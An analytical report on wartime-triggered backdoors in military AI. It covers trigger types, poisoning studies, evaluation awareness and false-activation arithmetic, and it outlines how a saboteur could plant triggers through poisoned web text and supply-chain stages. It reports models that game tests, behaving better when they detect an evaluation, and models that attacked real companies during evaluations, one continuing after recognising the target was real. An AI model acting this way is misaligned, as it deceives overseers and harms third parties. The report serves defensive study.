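# Dormant backdoors in military AI that activate only in real war

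## What a wartime backdoor is and why it is hard to rule out

A backdoor, also called a trojan, is hidden behaviour in an AI system that appears only under a particular condition. A military system with a backdoor triggered by war could behave correctly through every test and exercise, then refuse orders, work badly or attack its own side once real fighting starts.

In a hypothetical case, an air force buys a model that controls a group of armed drones. In six years of exercises, the model finds the mock targets, keeps formation, obeys the recall order and engages when a human controller authorises it. On the first morning of a war, the day's plan relies on the drones, but when the controllers authorise a strike, the drones hold their position. The radio link works and the orders carry valid codes, but the model outputs "do not engage" for every target. Nobody on the base can tell whether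 the cause is sabotage, a software fault or a jammed sensor.

A backdoor's trigger is the input or condition that activates it, and its payload is what the system does next. In the drone case, the payload is the refusal. No model receives "war" itself as an input, so a wartime trigger has to be something in the model's data that is present in real war and absent from peacetime use, tests and exercises.

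Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, writes a backdoor as a conditional policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions that has two modes. In a simplified notation:

$$P(a \mid s)=\begin{cases} P_{\text{normal}}(a \mid s) & \text{when } T(s)=0\\ P_{\text{payload}}(a \mid s) & \text{when } T(s)=1\end{cases}$$

Here *P* is the probability that the system chooses action *a* in situation *s*. The situation consists of the current input *x*, the surroundings *e* (retrieved documents, for instance), stored memory or configuration *m*, and the harness *h*, which is the software around the model that gives it tools and permissions. The system behaves normally when the trigger test *T* is 0 and delivers the payload when *T* is 1. Whoever plants the backdoor wants the payload to work reliably, ordinary performance to stay intact, and false activations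 (the backdoor switching on when its intended condition is absent) to be rare. False activations matter to the defender because they may expose the backdoor during an exercise.

If the planter succeeds completely, *T* = 0 in every test anyone runs. The sabotaged model then chooses the same actions with the same probabilities as a clean one throughout testing, so a perfect exercise record is equally likely from either, and the likelihood ratio is 1. Six years of good flying are strong evidence against ordinary faults, but they don't change the odds that the model has this backdoor. Real triggers probably distinguish war from testing less perfectly, which is one reason to keep testing.

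### What the system might do, and who might be responsible

Refusal is the easiest payload to notice. Operators see within minutes that the system has declined a valid order or stopped responding, and they can switch to manual control if they have kept the people and equipment for it. The damage is the lost time and the doubt about every other copy of the model.

Quiet degradation is harder to recognise. A target recogniser might miss somewhat more vehicles than it did in trials, or a planning model might favour slower routes, and staff could blame weather, jamming or enemy camouflage, which are all common in war. Miyazono's *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents* is a policy brief that asks for a $250 million US government pilot programme. It describes a hypothetical model that becomes dovish or unreliable when one city is mentioned and stays that way in its later answers to battlefield staff. Another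 of its examples is an intelligence system that leaves out selected information to lure forces into a vulnerable position.

In defection, the system acts against its own side. It might pass its owners' positions to the enemy or treat friendly units as targets. Defection is the hardest payload to plant, because the model needs both a working rule for harmful action and the means to carry it out.

An outside adversary could produce any of these by data poisoning, which means placing chosen examples in training data so that the model learns unwanted behaviour, or by tampering with a component that the developer gets from someone else. An insider could do it more easily. Matsuoka points out that the original developer controls the model's training, saved versions, evaluation and records of origin, so a disloyal employee with that access could plant a rule and also help the model pass evaluation.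 People who work on the model later can plant a rule too, including anyone who fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller and more specific set of data. The rule can also be outside the model, as an instruction in stored memory or in the surrounding software (*m* or *h* in the formula), and replacing the model would then leave it in place.

A flawed training process could also create a trigger that nobody intended. Researchers call this a natural trojan, and Miyazono's brief lists an "accidental trigger condition" alongside the malicious activation phrase. An accidental trigger is more likely than a planted one to be noticed early, because nobody has tuned it to stay silent in tests. But real war differs from training data in many ways at once, and a weakness that depends on one of those differences could stay hidden in peacetime.

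### Why nobody can simply read the model

A reviewer with the source code of an ordinary program can in principle find a line that compares today's date with a stored one and then disables the weapon. A neural network has no such line. It consists of a fairly short, well-understood arithmetic procedure and a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the procedure multiplies and adds to turn inputs into outputs. To train the model, the developer repeatedly runs examples through it, measures how far each output is from the wanted one, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Any rule the model learns, including "refuse when *T* = 1", exists as a pattern across many weights, many of which also serve ordinary behaviour. The owner can print every number and still not know what the model will do in an untested situation. Miyazono quotes Chris Olah, a researcher who studies the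 insides of neural networks, as saying that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built".

Military AI models are harder to inspect than missiles. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* recalls that the Soviet Union fielded two missiles with an identical first stage, the SS-20 and the SS-25. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned only the SS-20, and inspectors told the two apart by their neutron signatures. No comparable measurement exists for a model's weights. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer networks into parts that people can understand, has yet to produce findings that the whole field accepts. The same article compares the problem to logic bombs, malicious code that lies dormant until a set condition is met, and to malware that stays quiet when it detects a test environment. Security teams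 have long experience with both, though mostly in code they can take apart. The equivalent tools for neural networks are still being researched, which is why the US intelligence community set up its TrojAI programme.

### Always and never

Nuclear planners have faced a related demand for decades, which the political scientist Peter Feaver named the always/never dilemma. As Feaver (2017) told the US Senate in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, the weapons must always be available when the proper authority orders their use, even after a devastating attack, but must never be used accidentally or without authorisation. Steps that help meet one requirement can make the other harder to meet. If a government hands launch authority to lower commanders, an enemy's first strike is less likely to prevent retaliation, but a confused or disloyal officer is more likely to fire. Codes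 that lock warheads make unauthorised use less likely, but they also make it more likely that a first strike will prevent retaliation.

A system that refuses to act violates the "always" half of the requirement. Feaver's term for this is to "fail impotent", as distinct from failing safe. He explains that it can be dangerous even if no weapon goes off, because adversaries who believe that a clever first blow could make an arsenal unusable have a reason to strike early. An adversary who held the trigger to the other side's drones would have the same reason, and so would one who wrongly believed that he held it. Quiet degradation gradually undermines the "always" half too, without any single event that a commander could point to.

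A system that defects can break both halves by withholding the action its commanders ordered and performing one that nobody ordered. The harm may spread if the victim belongs to a third country. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) repeats a warning, from a 2023 discussion of AI in nuclear command, that it would be exceedingly difficult to calm the situation once another state had mistaken an accident caused by a military AI for aggression.

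Weapons that behave differently in real use are not new. Feaver told the senators that American warheads carry sensors that block detonation unless the weapon goes through the exact sequence of spin, gravity and change in altitude that belongs to an intended use. The designers of this safeguard chose it, wrote it down and can test its parts on a bench. Nobody chose or wrote down a rule that a network has learned unnoticed, and its parts can't be tested that way. Wartime behaviour that can't be fully tested also predates AI. In *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3*, Narang (2019) describes states that plan to release their nuclear weapons only very late in a war, and observes that such a command system "can never really be tested fully until the time actually comes".

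The nuclear standard fits other weapons only loosely. A drone that fires without orders is a smaller disaster than an unauthorised nuclear launch, and *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon for now. But a conventional force that has built its plans around AI still needs both halves of the standard: its weapons must work when ordered and never fire without orders.

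### What armed forces already use

What a backdoor could do depends on what the model carrying it is used for. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the US Congress's audit office, puts the official number of AI use cases across the Department of Defense at 378 as of February. One of the oldest is Maven, which began in 2017 and detects and identifies objects in imagery and video. The report also examines automatic target recognition and agentic AI, which uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, adds that the surveyed projects included weapons for target recognition and counter-camouflage, and that officials said such work does not always closely follow the department's guidelines.

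Language models have also moved into command work. The Maven Smart System, a platform that grew out of the same project, combines sensor data with tools that recommend targets. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) reports that the system has supported strikes in Iraq, Syria and Iran and that its tools include models from Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. More than 100,000 personnel now use it, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Toh and Mullins, who argue for less dependence on private vendors, also stress that the military largely rents this technology, which limits its capacity to oversee the models and the data behind them. The military therefore has to take much of the models' training history on trust.

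The military's most widespread use of AI is also its most ordinary, the commercial chatbot. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for these chatbots, has drawn more than 1.7 million unique users since December 2025 (Cody, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness*). ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini there at the end of August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Officials have also begun to deploy frontier models tuned for military work, and the Pentagon was poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October after a dispute over limits on how the military may use the company's models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

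Help Net Security notes that contractors are building systems that assign tasks to drones automatically, so the hypothetical case is not remote. But most documented uses of military AI are analysis, planning and paperwork, with people acting on the output. A backdoor in these systems could not fire a weapon by itself. It would more likely make the output subtly worse, and a single compromised model could distort many decisions before anyone noticed the pattern.

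### How far the evidence reaches

Matsuoka, who works at the Japanese research institute RIKEN, calls his scenario "Order 66", after the command in *Star Wars* that turns an army of soldiers with hidden implants against its own commanders. He asks what would have to be true at the same time for software agents built on language models to do something similar, and he writes the common core as

$$I \wedge D \wedge T \wedge A \wedge W \wedge U$$

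A wartime backdoor succeeds only if six conditions all hold. Someone must have implanted a harmful rule (*I*), the rule must stay dormant until needed (*D*), and something must activate it (*T*). The agent must have the authority to act (*A*) on a target that matters (*W*), and containment and recovery must fail (*U*). For mass effect, the rule or its trigger must also reach many copies of the agent. Matsuoka declines to multiply success rates from different experiments into one probability because the experiments used incompatible systems and measures.

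This report grades its evidence on four levels. Level A is a deliberate, measured demonstration under controlled conditions. Level B is worrying behaviour in a real product or released model where nobody has established malice. Level C is a confirmed incident outside the laboratory, and Level D is conjecture. Sleeper Agents, which showed that a rule planted in a language model could survive later safety training, is Level A evidence. So is AgentPoison, which placed a few malicious records in the memory of several agents, including one for autonomous driving, and triggered the chosen behaviour in more than 80 per cent of attempts on average. A Level C incident occurred in July 2025, when an attacker inserted a destructive instruction into an official release of Amazon's coding assistant and only a syntax error kept it from running.

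Matsuoka's central rule is that the grades for individual links cannot be added together to grade the whole chain. Good evidence for every link shows that each link is feasible, but the chain earns Level C only when someone observes a real event that runs from one end to the other. In the evidence he reviewed, up to 5 August 2026, he found no public case of such an event and no public forensic confirmation of a learned backdoor in the weights of any released model.

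Matsuoka's chain ends in destructive action by software agents, so it covers defection better than refusal. A drone that holds its fire needs neither authority nor a target, so *A* and *W* are no longer required. The protection Matsuoka trusts most, an independent gate outside the model that blocks forbidden actions, could stop a defecting system from firing but would not help against refusal, because it cannot make a drone fire. On this reading, refusal needs fewer things to go wrong than the scenario he analysed, although nobody has demonstrated it in a weapon with a backdoor trigger tied to the outbreak of war.

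The lack of a public case is some evidence against wartime backdoors, but weaker evidence than it would be for most kinds of failure. A dormant backdoor causes no incident until it is triggered, and an armed force that found one in its own weapons would have strong reasons to keep the discovery secret.

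## How a model could tell real war from an exercise

In the hypothetical drone case, the trigger test *T* is false through six years of exercises and true on the first morning of the war. The drones have the same controllers and radio links in both, so something else in the data that reaches the model has to differ. It could be a signal the attacker sends, a date, an observable feature of combat, or a judgement the model infers from many cues. With a signal or a date, a person decides when the payload should start, and the model only has to recognise one thing. The other two require the model to distinguish war from peace by itself, and it can get that wrong.

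### Four kinds of wartime trigger

The attacker can wait for the war and then send the system a particular input as a signal. This method is the simplest for the model, which only has to recognize the signal and doesn't need any concept of war. An exercise would reproduce the signal only by coincidence, or if the defenders already knew it. The backdoor can activate by mistake if something harmless resembles the signal. The signal can also fail to arrive, because armed forces isolate their networks and jam each other's communications in wartime. Matsuoka adds that the person who sends a trigger need not be the person who planted the rule, and that someone else may discover the trigger and reuse it much later. A backdoor meant for one war could therefore activate in another, or in peacetime if a third party chose to trigger it.

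A date trigger needs only a clock, or text from which the model can work out roughly what the date is, so nobody has to send a signal. Testers can easily reproduce the date by setting the clock forward, provided they also change everything else that carries a date. But wars rarely start on a date known in advance. If the date comes before the war, the system fails in peacetime, probably in every copy on the same day, and its owner has time to investigate. The backdoor does nothing if war starts before the date. A date trigger therefore makes most sense for an attacker who also decides when the war begins.

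Observable features of combat, such as heavy jamming, live weapons fire or loss of contact with headquarters, could trigger a backdoor if the system has a sensor or data feed that registers them. Units already practise under jamming and fire live ammunition on ranges, and any feature that exercises reproduce well would set off the backdoor in front of the people running them. That leaves features that are too dangerous, expensive or politically awkward to stage. Accidents, border clashes and other countries' wars can produce those too, so the backdoor could also misfire outside an exercise. Natural trojans, which are weaknesses a model picks up by accident, would most likely respond to observable features too, because they come from regularities in the model's data and not from a secret signal.

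Inferring that the fighting is real is much more demanding, because the model would have to combine many weak cues, such as news reports, the tone of orders, casualty figures and the pace of supply requests. A drone's flight controller receives too little information for that, but a language model that reads a headquarters' message traffic might receive enough. An exercise would reproduce the trigger only if it were consistent across every document and feed the model can read, and a single reference to the exercise director could reveal that it is an exercise. The model may mistake a convincing exercise for war, which exposes the backdoor, or mistake the war for an exercise, which leaves the backdoor dormant throughout.

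According to Matsuoka's paper, the number of possible triggers grows combinatorially when a trigger can depend on retrieved documents, the tools a model has, or information that builds up over several turns of conversation. Testing the model in a chat window therefore cannot certify what it will do inside different software.

### Backdoors that respond to future events

The published experiment closest to a wartime trigger concerns dates. *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (Price et al., 2024) builds on the fact that developers train and test a model on data about past events. If the model can recognise news from after its cut-off, the point where its training data ends, that is a clue that it is no longer being trained or tested.

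The researchers first tested whether language models can tell past events from future ones. They prompted models to place events in time, and they trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the models' activations (the intermediate numbers a network computes while processing text). The models could tell the two apart. The probes classified the large majority of cases correctly but got a noticeable share wrong.

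Price and colleagues then trained models to behave normally on headlines from before the cut-off and to deliver a payload on headlines from after it. The backdoors worked. The researchers also found a direction in the activations that represented the date, and pushing the activations along it changed how often the backdoor fired. This is some evidence that the backdoors depended on the models' representation of time rather than on incidental wording.

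Safety fine-tuning on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers removed the date-based backdoors fairly easily, but it worked poorly against backdoors with simpler triggers. The difference was smaller in the larger model the researchers tested. They concluded that standard safety measures were enough at the scale they had studied. That scale is small by the standards of 2026, and the shrinking difference is a reason not to extend their conclusion to much larger models.

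The design is flawed as a wartime trigger because news from after the cut-off also arrives in peacetime. In the drone case, a backdoor of this type would probably have activated in the first year of exercises, as soon as the model received current reports. It could get past a developer's tests before release, but an armed force that trains with up-to-date information would have a good chance of setting it off.

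### Triggers that are absent from the training data

A defender who suspects data poisoning may not find the trigger by searching the training data, as Betley and colleagues showed in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025). They call a backdoor inductive when neither the trigger nor the behaviour appears in the fine-tuning data, and the model arrives at both by generalising from what it learned before fine-tuning.

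In their demonstration, the researchers fine-tuned a model on the Terminator's goals in the second film, where he protects people. None of the examples showed him as a killer. When the researchers told the model that it was the year of the first film, in which he is a killer, it adopted the killer's goals. The model had presumably learned the films' plots in its original training and used them to infer the goals that the examples left out.

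A large language model has also been trained on a great deal of writing about war, including accounts of mutiny and defection. In principle, it could learn an unstated rule about wartime from fine-tuning data that never mentions war. Betley and colleagues did not test this, and a famous film character who switches from killer to protector provides a much clearer pattern to complete than anything in ordinary military paperwork. Still, their result undermines the argument that a model cannot have a wartime trigger if its fine-tuning data contains nothing about war. It also makes malice harder to establish, because someone could assemble data with this effect by accident.

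### How well models recognise a test

Whether a model could infer war from many cues is an open question, but researchers have measured a related ability called evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it rather than using it for real. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 already showed this ability in September 2025. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that the model showed awareness of a test about 13 per cent of the time, by challenging the evaluators or refusing to answer. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal features linked to artificial scenarios, the model mentioned tests less often and in some cases misbehaved more. Also in September, OpenAI (2025) wrote in *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* that it had no evidence that deployed frontier models could suddenly "flip a switch" and begin seriously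 harmful scheming.

The ability has grown since then. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of OpenAI's safety documentation for two late-2026 models, quotes the company's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

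In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) tested more systematically whether models can tell evaluations from ordinary use. They asked twelve models to classify 746 records of conversations and software tasks, 413 from evaluations and 333 from ordinary use. Because models respond differently to the wording of a question, they chose up to five questions for each model from a pool of twenty. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test record receives a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did best in its family.

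These scores probably overstate what a model would notice unprompted. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper bound because the question draws attention to the possibility of a test, and they did not check whether the models answered honestly. Style also affected the answers. In one experiment, every model rated real-use records written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most lifelike. Which model had written a record explained 11.25 per cent of the variation in scores, where an unbiased measurement would have shown none. A military model could likewise seem to recognise an exercise when it was responding to how one headquarters formats its messages.

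Models can also represent the distinction internally without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined six open-weight models in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. They reused 16 pairs of prompts from Hua and colleagues (2025), in which one prompt had the model talking to a real user and the other to an AI evaluator, and used the difference in activations to define a direction inside each model. They then tested whether that direction separated real conversations from benchmark questions. The AUROC was above 0.7 at each model's best layer but below chance at several other layers.

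The models' written output showed far less. Heidari and colleagues had another model grade the output for signs of awareness, and at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers showed none. The correlation between the internal measure and the written one never exceeded 0.19. A model's written output is therefore a poor guide to whether it has classified its situation as a test. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic has conceded that its own models may recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers currently believe. Heidari and colleagues also had versions of the Olmo models from several stages of training, and in these the internal distinction was present before fine-tuning and became sharper with it.

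### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Recognising real war matters for a backdoor only if the model's behaviour depends on it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises work that found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are abilities that vary independently. It also cites a study in which reasoning models often behaved much the same whether or not they wrote that they were being tested.

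Anthropic's recent model Fable 5.2 may be an exception. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports tests on a task that tempts models to cheat, with and without an opening line stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs without the line and 7 per cent with it. For Fable 5.1, the rates were 57 and 53 per cent. The author calls the work very tentative because it took a couple of days and the comparison covers one environment. If the result holds up, a released model behaves very differently when given a single sentence about its situation. This resembles a backdoor's two-mode policy, though nothing suggests that anyone planted it. It is Level B evidence at most on the four-level scale.

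Models can also, unexpectedly, behave worse in a test than in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in roughly matching cases from real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. Their success seems to have depended a good deal on what they thought the test was about. They succeeded in 61.3 per cent of runs where they correctly inferred that it was about warnings, but in 22.8 per cent of runs where they supposed that it was about resisting malicious instructions. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that the models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the test remained useful for ranking them.

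The same study gives a rough error rate for telling tests from real use. Depending on the model, models mentioned a test in their written reasoning in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test cases, but also in 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real ones, so they mistake real work for a test quite often. Realistic simulation makes the two settings harder to tell apart. In *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, OpenAI researchers found that rates of evaluation awareness in simulated deployment were close to those in production, while rates in traditional tests were not.

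None of these studies compared war with an exercise. An exercise has real people, equipment and radio traffic, so its data may look far more like ordinary use than a benchmark question does. A model that has processed years of exercises could even classify a real war as artificial because the war looks unfamiliar.

### When models took real targets for simulated ones

Something like that happened in cybersecurity tests in 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. Each model's task was to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the internet connection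 was live because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the environment.

Four of the runs used Claude Opus 4.7. Its fictional target shared a name with a real company's website, and when the model had trouble reaching the simulated target, it attacked the real company. It extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

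Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Early in the run, the model had written that this would be a real attack, and not acceptable, if the internet were real. It then wrongly concluded that the environment was staged, partly because it did not recognise the authorities behind the genuine security certificates and partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. When automated scanners began installing the package, the model treated them as scripted parts of the test.

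In the remaining incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Later in the run, it worked out that the machine was in a cloud account unrelated to the task, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

Mythos 5 took a true date as proof that the scenario was staged. Price and colleagues had trained their models to do the opposite, treating information from after the training cut-off as a sign of real use and starting the payload. The opening events of a war will be later than anything in a model's training data and unlike most of it, so a backdoor that relied on the model's own judgement might well fail to activate because the model classified the war as fiction. For an armed force whose models have no backdoor, the same mistake is dangerous because a model that takes real targets for simulated ones may act with less restraint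 than its owners expect.

Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. What operators tell a model about its situation can evidently outweigh strong evidence to the contrary. Anthropic cautions that these were isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison, and argues that the models' false belief was reasonable given their instructions. It saw no sign that any of them was pursuing a goal of its own. The incidents caused confirmed harm outside the laboratory, but they are evidence about models mistaking their situation, not about backdoors.

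### How rare a false activation must be

Errors of this kind matter to an attacker because peace lasts a long time. Suppose an armed force owns 1,000 systems with the same backdoor and runs them through 2,000 days of peace, or about five and a half years. That makes

$$1{,}000 \times 2{,}000 = 2{,}000{,}000 \text{ system-days}$$

If each system has a probability *p* of activating falsely on any given day, the expected number of false activations is 2,000,000 × *p*. To keep that number below one, the attacker needs

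$$p < \frac{1}{2{,}000{,}000} = 5 \times 10^{-7}$$

which is 5 in 10 million. Even then the backdoor is not safe from discovery. If every system-day is independent of the others, the chance of getting through the whole period with no false activation at exactly that rate is

$$(1-p)^{2{,}000{,}000} \approx e^{-1} \approx 0.37$$

so there is a 63 per cent chance of at least one. An attacker who wanted a 95 per cent chance of none would need a daily rate of about 1 in 39 million.

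No published measurement discussed here comes near these rates. OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research use the word metagaming for a model's reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee it. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* cites OpenAI's count of confirmed metagaming in about 0.01 per cent of a sample of its internal Codex conversations, and a commenter there suspects the true share is higher. Metagaming is not a mistake about war, so the figure only gives a sense of scale. If a wartime trigger misfired at the same rate, in 1 conversation in 10,000, and each of the 1,000 systems had one conversation a day, the force would see about 200 false activations over the period. At 4.6 per cent, the lowest rate at which the models in the Codex study mentioned a test during real use, it would see 92,000. A stricter trigger would misfire less often but would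 be more likely to miss the real war.

By this arithmetic, days without an activation count most against triggers that depend on the model's own reading of events. Two thousand such days are some evidence against a crude combat trigger, but almost none against a trigger that waits for a signal nobody has sent yet or a date that has not arrived, because that kind may have almost no chance of going off early.

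### Why correlated errors matter

The 63 per cent figure assumed that each system errs independently, but copies of one model don't, because they have the same weights and may receive the same weather, exercise script and news on a given day. An input that fools one copy will probably fool the others that receive it. Matsuoka makes the same point about attacks on software agents, where common exposure invalidates the usual assumption that failures are independent.

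If the systems' errors are correlated, the expected number of false activations stays the same, but they are more likely to happen together. In the table, each system has a daily false activation rate of 5 in 10 million, and only the correlation between their errors varies.

| How the systems err | Independent chances in 2,000 days | Chance of any false activation | Systems affected at once |
|---|---|---|---|
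| Each one separately | 2,000,000 | 63% | 1 |
| In 20 groups of 50 | 40,000 | 2% | 50 |
| All 1,000 together | 2,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

In every row, the expected number of affected systems is one. If all the systems err together, though, that average comes from a 1-in-1,000 chance that the whole force misfires on the same day, and otherwise nothing happens. An attacker who only wanted fewer than one expected *incident*, however many systems it involved, could then accept a daily error rate of up to 5 in 10,000, a thousand times the original limit. But any incident would be impossible to overlook, whereas one drone that refuses an order looks like a routine fault.

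Defenders who count system-days can overestimate how much a clean record proves, because systems can err together. Suppose 1,000 systems run for 2,000 days without a false activation. If all 2 million system-days are independent, the owner can be 95 per cent confident that the daily rate per system is below about 1.5 in a million. If the systems always err together, the same record only supports a limit of about 1.5 in 1,000. Extra copies of a model add little evidence when they all go through the same exercise, and 2,000 days of the same routine may amount to far fewer than 2,000 independent trials. Giving different units different conditions brings the number of independent trials closer to the number of system-days.

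The calculation also assumes that staff notice every false activation. If they recognise only one in ten as more than an ordinary fault, the attacker can tolerate a daily rate ten times higher, 5 in a million, and still expect fewer than one discovery. With quiet degradation, staff could notice a much smaller share. A force would remove much of this advantage if it logged each unexplained refusal or odd output, kept the exact inputs that preceded it, and replayed them on other copies of the model.

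## How an adversary or insider could plant the trigger

A saboteur could plant the trigger at any stage of building or updating a military model. A developer first trains a base model, often on text and images from the public web. A contractor or a military team then fine-tunes it for its task, other contractors connect it to sensors, software and weapons, and a vendor sends out new versions for as long as it stays in service. Early on, the saboteur needs very little access but knows almost nothing about the weapon the model will end up in. Later, he can know the weapon well but needs access that few people have.

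| Stage | Who has access | What a saboteur could change | What he could not control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training data | Anyone who can post on the web | A tiny share of the text that crawlers collect | Which pages pass the filters, which developer uses them, and all later training |
| Base model | The developer's staff, its cloud hosts, and intruders with stolen credentials | Training data, training software and saved weights | Which customers choose the model and how they adapt it |
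| Fine-tuning | Contractors, data labellers and military technical staff | The examples that teach the model its military task | Other people's review of the data, and later retraining |
| Integration | Systems contractors and software suppliers | Added components, stored instructions, memory and tools | Usually the weights themselves, and the tests of the whole system |
| Updates | The vendor, maintenance staff, and anyone who breaks into the delivery channel | Anything above, in the version that goes to war | When units install the update, and whether another soon replaces it |

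### Poisoned web pages

Developers train larger models on more text. If a poisoner needed a fixed share of that text, such as 0.1 per cent, the largest models would be the hardest to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether poisoning requires a fixed share in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights), and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. The largest models received more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

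The attack was meant to make a poisoned model write normally until a trigger phrase appeared, then produce gibberish. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is, and treated a rise of 50 as visible damage. Perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text.

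The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They poisoned the data so that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, would comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

Souly and colleagues did not put their pretrained models through realistic safety training, and in a related experiment further clean training slowly weakened the backdoor. They also left open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned documents. Matsuoka cautions that the result does not prove that 250 documents could install a complex data-theft policy in a frontier model. Gibberish is a poor proxy for defection, which requires a working plan, but a better one for refusal, because a headquarters assistant that produces nonsense on the first day of a war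 is about as useless as one that refuses orders.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned web text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer through typed commands. The payload was a fixed command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. The attacker can change the script at any time, so the same command could deliver new orders years later.

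The researchers compared two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which someone must place where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which would occur naturally on that company's machines. When poison made up 0.1 per cent of the text, the largest model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7 per cent of requests containing such a path, but for only 10.5 per cent of those containing the rare string. Without a trigger, the command appeared in at most 0.06 per cent of samples, and the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on tests of ability. The test was too small to show whether false activations are rare enough to keep the backdoor hidden through a long peace.

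The strong result required a poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent. By the paper's own proportions, that is about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed for gibberish. With 2,500 documents, the rare string still worked, but on only 1.4 per cent of requests and in a single training run. Hu and colleagues did not try the file-path trigger at these lower doses. They also trained every model on the same amount of text, so their results can't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share matters for this kind of payload. They have not shown that an equally durable backdoor could have a payload that adapts to its surroundings or a trigger that combines several cues. A model would need a trigger that combines cues to infer war from many weak signs.

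### Getting past the filters

Most of what people post on the web never reaches a training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for text planted in comment sections. They found comments on 3.4 per cent of the web pages they sampled. When they simulated the attack, 71.9 per cent of the planted comments survived the conversion of web pages to plain text, and 5.5 per cent of those survived the filters that developers use to remove poor material. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore

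$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

or about 0.13 per cent. At that rate, a poisoner would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the data, which automated posting could manage. To get 500,000 in, he would have to try nearly 400 million. That second figure combines two studies that used different kinds of text, so it is only a rough guide, but a campaign on that scale would be much harder to hide. In either case, the poisoner can't choose which pages get through.

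Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims.

There is some direct evidence that hostile text gets into training data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examined tools that website owners use against AI companies, including Nepenthes, which traps web crawlers in a maze of junk pages. One archived page from such a maze had ended up in FineWeb, the public training set that Hu and colleagues also used. The study ran published poisoning attacks through reproductions of developers' filters, and the poisoned text passed about as often as clean text.

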